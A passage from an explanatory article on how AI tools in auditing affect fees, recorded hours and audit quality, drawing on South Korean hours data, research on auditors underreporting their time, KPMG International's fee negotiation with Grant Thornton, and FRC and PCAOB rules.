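Law and Shen compared each office with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between offices but not for other changes that happen when an office hires an AI specialist. For example, an office that is winning clients may hire both an AI specialist and more auditors.

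A client's own use of AI could also confound the results, since better software may make a company easier or riskier to audit. But it doesn't seem to affect fees much. *Client AI Adoption and Auditing* (Park, Wu and colleagues) found no systematic change in audit fees when US companies adopted AI between 2010 and 2022.

A harder problem is that AI may give auditors more to check. It does save time on some tasks. Law and Shen cite research in which drones and counting software cut an inventory count from 681 hours to 19. But suppose an auditor used to check a sample of 200 invoices, which took 50 hours at fifteen minutes each. If software now scans all 500,000 invoices and flags one in a thousand as unusual, the auditor has 500 to check, which takes 125 hours at the same rate.

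If the fee stays the same, the client receives a more thorough audit for its money, and a regression on fees would not measure that benefit. The company's managers might still prefer a discount. Much of the value of a better audit goes to investors and lenders, who don't negotiate the fee.

### What published hours add

Published hours make it possible to split the fee into two parts:

fee = hours × fee per hour

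Suppose AI cuts the $300,000 audit from 2,000 hours to 1,600. At $150 an hour, the time saved is worth $60,000. If the fee drops to $285,000, the client receives $15,000 of that, so the pass-through is 25%, and the firm's fee per hour rises to about $178. A researcher who had only the fees would find a 5% cut but couldn't tell whether the firm had passed on all of the saving or a small part of it.

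Korean researchers already use the data this way for other questions. *Do Auditors Adjust Labour Allocation in Response to Client Media Coverage* reports that auditors put more hours into companies that receive more press attention, and that total fees rise while the fee per hour stays the same. In *Abnormal audit fees and accounting quality*, Lee and Choi found that unusually high fees in Korea were linked to worse accounting only when the fee equation left out hours. Without data on hours, a researcher might have concluded that companies were buying their auditors' goodwill.

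The average audit fee for listed companies in South Korea fell from 265 million won (about $174,000) in 2023 to 252 million in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Falling Audit Fees for Listed Companies*, and to 246 million in 2026 for companies whose financial year ends in December. In June 2026 the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), the country's financial regulator, told the audit heads of 12 large firms that audit hours were falling along with fees.

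That pattern could mean that AI is saving time and clients are getting the benefit, or that auditors are doing less. The table shows how each explanation would appear in the published figures.

| Explanation | Hours | Fee | Fee per hour | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves time, firm keeps the saving | Fall | Unchanged | Rises | Errors don't increase |
| AI saves time, client gets the saving | Fall | Falls | Unchanged | Errors don't increase |
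| Price war, same work | Unchanged | Falls | Falls | Firms earn less per audit |
| Auditors skip work | Fall | Falls | Unchanged | More errors come to light later |
| AI widens the audit | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Auditors test more transactions |

Audit hours and fees can fall because AI saves time and clients are charged less, or because auditors skip work. Even the Korean data therefore need to be read alongside a measure of audit quality.

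The timing suggests that fees fell more because of a price war than because of AI. For several years the government had periodically assigned auditors to many listed companies. In 2023 companies began choosing their own auditors again, and large firms started undercutting each other for the biggest clients, Herald Business reports. Firms at the June meeting said that checking AI's work takes a lot of staff time, and that it was too early to know whether savings from AI could cover both the lower fees and the cost of developing the tools.

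South Korea also has an official version of reference hours. Since 2019, standard audit hours have indicated how long an audit should take. Hours and fees both rose after the standard began, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement*, but companies doubted that the extra hours had clearly improved quality. The standard can now be lower where digital audit technology makes the work more efficient, as The Asia Business Daily's *To Companies Excelling in Governance and Utilizing Digital Audit Technology* explains. This keeps clients from paying for unnecessary hours, but it could bring back the ratchet effect, because a firm that proves its software saves time loses its best argument for the old fee.

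### Overtime that auditors hide

All of these calculations depend on accurate time records, and auditors are known to record too few hours. Accounting researchers have studied this habit, which they call underreporting of time, since the 1970s. After agreeing on a fee, a firm gives its staff a time budget for each part of the audit. A junior auditor who goes over budget may look slow, so she finishes the work in the evening and leaves those hours off her time sheet. In the 1990s David Otley and Bernard Pierce surveyed senior audit staff in Ireland and found that tighter budgets went with more underreporting and more skipped or superficial work.

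A dishonest lawyer who bills by the hour adds hours to the timesheet, and the client pays for them. When a junior auditor on a fixed-fee audit leaves hours off her timesheet, the client's bill doesn't change, but she deceives her own firm. Next year's budget will then be too tight, because the firm bases it on her false record. Her manager may have little reason to ask questions, since staying within budget makes the manager look good too.

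AI could push time records in the other direction. Suppose a section of the audit has a budget of 100 hours but really takes 130 by hand, and AI cuts the time to 90.

| | Hours worked | Hours recorded | Saving in the firm's records | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, with hidden overtime | 130 | 100 | | |
| AI, accurate record | 90 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| AI, still records 100 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 40 |

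If the junior auditor records her hours accurately, the firm gains ten hours and she gets back thirty that she used to work unpaid. If she keeps recording 100, she gets the other ten as well and protects next year's budget from a cut. Either way, she keeps most of the time saved, and anyone studying the recorded hours would conclude that AI had saved little time.

Recorded hours could fail to show the time saved even if nobody lies about AI. If an auditor worked more than 100 hours on a job last year but recorded only 100, and AI cut the work to exactly 100 hours this year, she could record every hour accurately and the firm's figures would stay the same, even though she worked less.

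This is a prediction from incentives, not a measurement. Many junior auditors would have a reason to record fewer hours instead, because finishing under budget impresses a manager. But Korean firms have a reason to keep their recorded hours up, because the FSS has said it will inspect auditors whose hours fall sharply without good reason. A firm that saved 30% of its time with AI might find it safer to report a saving of 10%. The regulator also told firms to manage their time data more reliably, since the standard hours are based on it.

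### KPMG's own audit

One clear example of a client demanding a share of the gains from AI is KPMG International, the UK-based body that coordinates KPMG's national audit firms. In 2025 it told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on the savings from AI and threatened to look for another auditor unless the firm cut its fee significantly, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*. Michaela Peisger, a former audit partner who became chief financial officer at the start of that year, led the negotiations.

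The fee fell from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025, a 14% cut. Grant Thornton would have received it in sterling, so the exchange rate affects the exact percentage.

Grant Thornton would not discuss the negotiations. It said good audits depend heavily on expert human judgment and its fees cover both its people and its technology. "As these two elements evolve, pricing models may do the same," it added. A few months earlier, its head of digital audit had written that the work was becoming "faster" and "smarter." That claim is hard to reconcile with a refusal to lower the price.

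KPMG International was in an equally awkward position, because KPMG's own audit clients can now repeat its argument. It told reporters that AI can create efficiencies but also costs money to develop and run, and that AI's most powerful effect on audits will probably be better quality. Yet KPMG's technology chief for audit expects "next to no human beings" to do routine testing at the firm within two to three years, according to Bloomberg Government's opinion article *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026). If he is right, the cost of human judgment will justify much less of the fee than it does now.

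The case shows that a client can successfully use AI as a bargaining argument, but not that AI made the audit 14% cheaper to carry out. KPMG International also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton had been its auditor long enough to work faster. Either argument, or the threat to leave, might have won a discount without AI. Nobody has published the hours, so Grant Thornton could have saved more than 14% and kept the rest, or saved nothing and accepted a lower profit.

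Few clients could bargain as well as KPMG International, which knows from its own business how long an audit takes and what AI can do. In-house lawyers use the same kind of experience to check a law firm's bill. Most companies were still paying more for audits. A survey of Europe by Ideagen Audit Analytics, published in November 2025, found that average audit fees had risen in every country except one.

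American audit clients seem unsure how much they benefit from AI. FEI Daily's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value* describes a survey with 95 responses, collected between September 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were evenly split on whether AI had improved audit quality, and many said it had made processing faster without adding much insight. A third of chief financial officers were considering a new auditor, partly because of rising fees. The survey is small, but it suggests more companies may soon try KPMG's approach.

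### What regulators ask about AI

The claim that AI benefits clients through better audits is hard to test because the firms making it haven't measured the effect. In June 2025 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools. The Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars all used such tools widely, but none formally tracked the tools' effect on audit quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). KPMG's British firm therefore could not prove that the benefit of AI had gone into audit quality.

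The regulator published its first guidance on AI in audits at the same time. FRC (2025) encourages firms to use AI and requires them to document AI tools on the audit file, the auditor's record of the work, in as much detail as the tool and its role warrant. An inspector can read that file, but the investors who rely on the audit can't. Even the inspector can't learn from a description of the tool how many hours it saved.

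In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Law and Shen quote a 2017 speech in which a board member warned that data tools "are not substitutes for the auditor's knowledge, judgment," and professional skepticism. In 2024 the board adopted amendments on using technology to analyze electronic data, for audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. An auditor who uses software to pick out unusual transactions has to investigate whether they point to an error or a weak control. For the auditor with 500 flagged invoices, the 125 hours of checking are part of the job. The amendments cover technology-assisted analysis in general and don't require a company to tell investors how much of its audit AI performed.

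### When the discount is larger than the saving

A client that demands a discount for AI may ask for more than AI has saved. Suppose the company paying $300,000 wins a 10% cut. At $150 an hour, the firm has to save 200 hours to make up the $30,000. If AI frees 400 hours and checking its output takes 100, the firm saves 300 hours net, which more than covers the discount. If checking takes 300, it saves only 100 hours net. The firm then has to cover the other $15,000 by accepting less profit, relying on staff to work unpaid evenings, or testing less.

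Testing less is tempting because hardly anyone can see the difference, which is also why sellers in the credence-goods experiments provided too little. In auditing, the company that pays may also be content with a less thorough audit, because its managers don't necessarily want the auditor to find mistakes in their accounts.

Similar complaints have already appeared in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *"We'll Cut 40 Million Won Off"... Audit Fees Hit 5-Year Low* quoted a warning that auditors sometimes skip items they consider less important. A mid-sized firm's representative blamed the largest firms for cutting prices to make up for slower growth. The article reports what people in the industry say and doesn't establish how often it happens.

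The FSS's plan to inspect audits whose hours fall too far could catch some of this, but it could also punish firms for saving time honestly. A firm that fears inspection has a reason to avoid AI or to record hours nobody worked. The regulator would do better to choose some audits with sharply lower hours and some without, have inspectors retest part of each, and compare the errors they find. If the faster audits were just as sound, clients would have good reason to ask for a lower fee.
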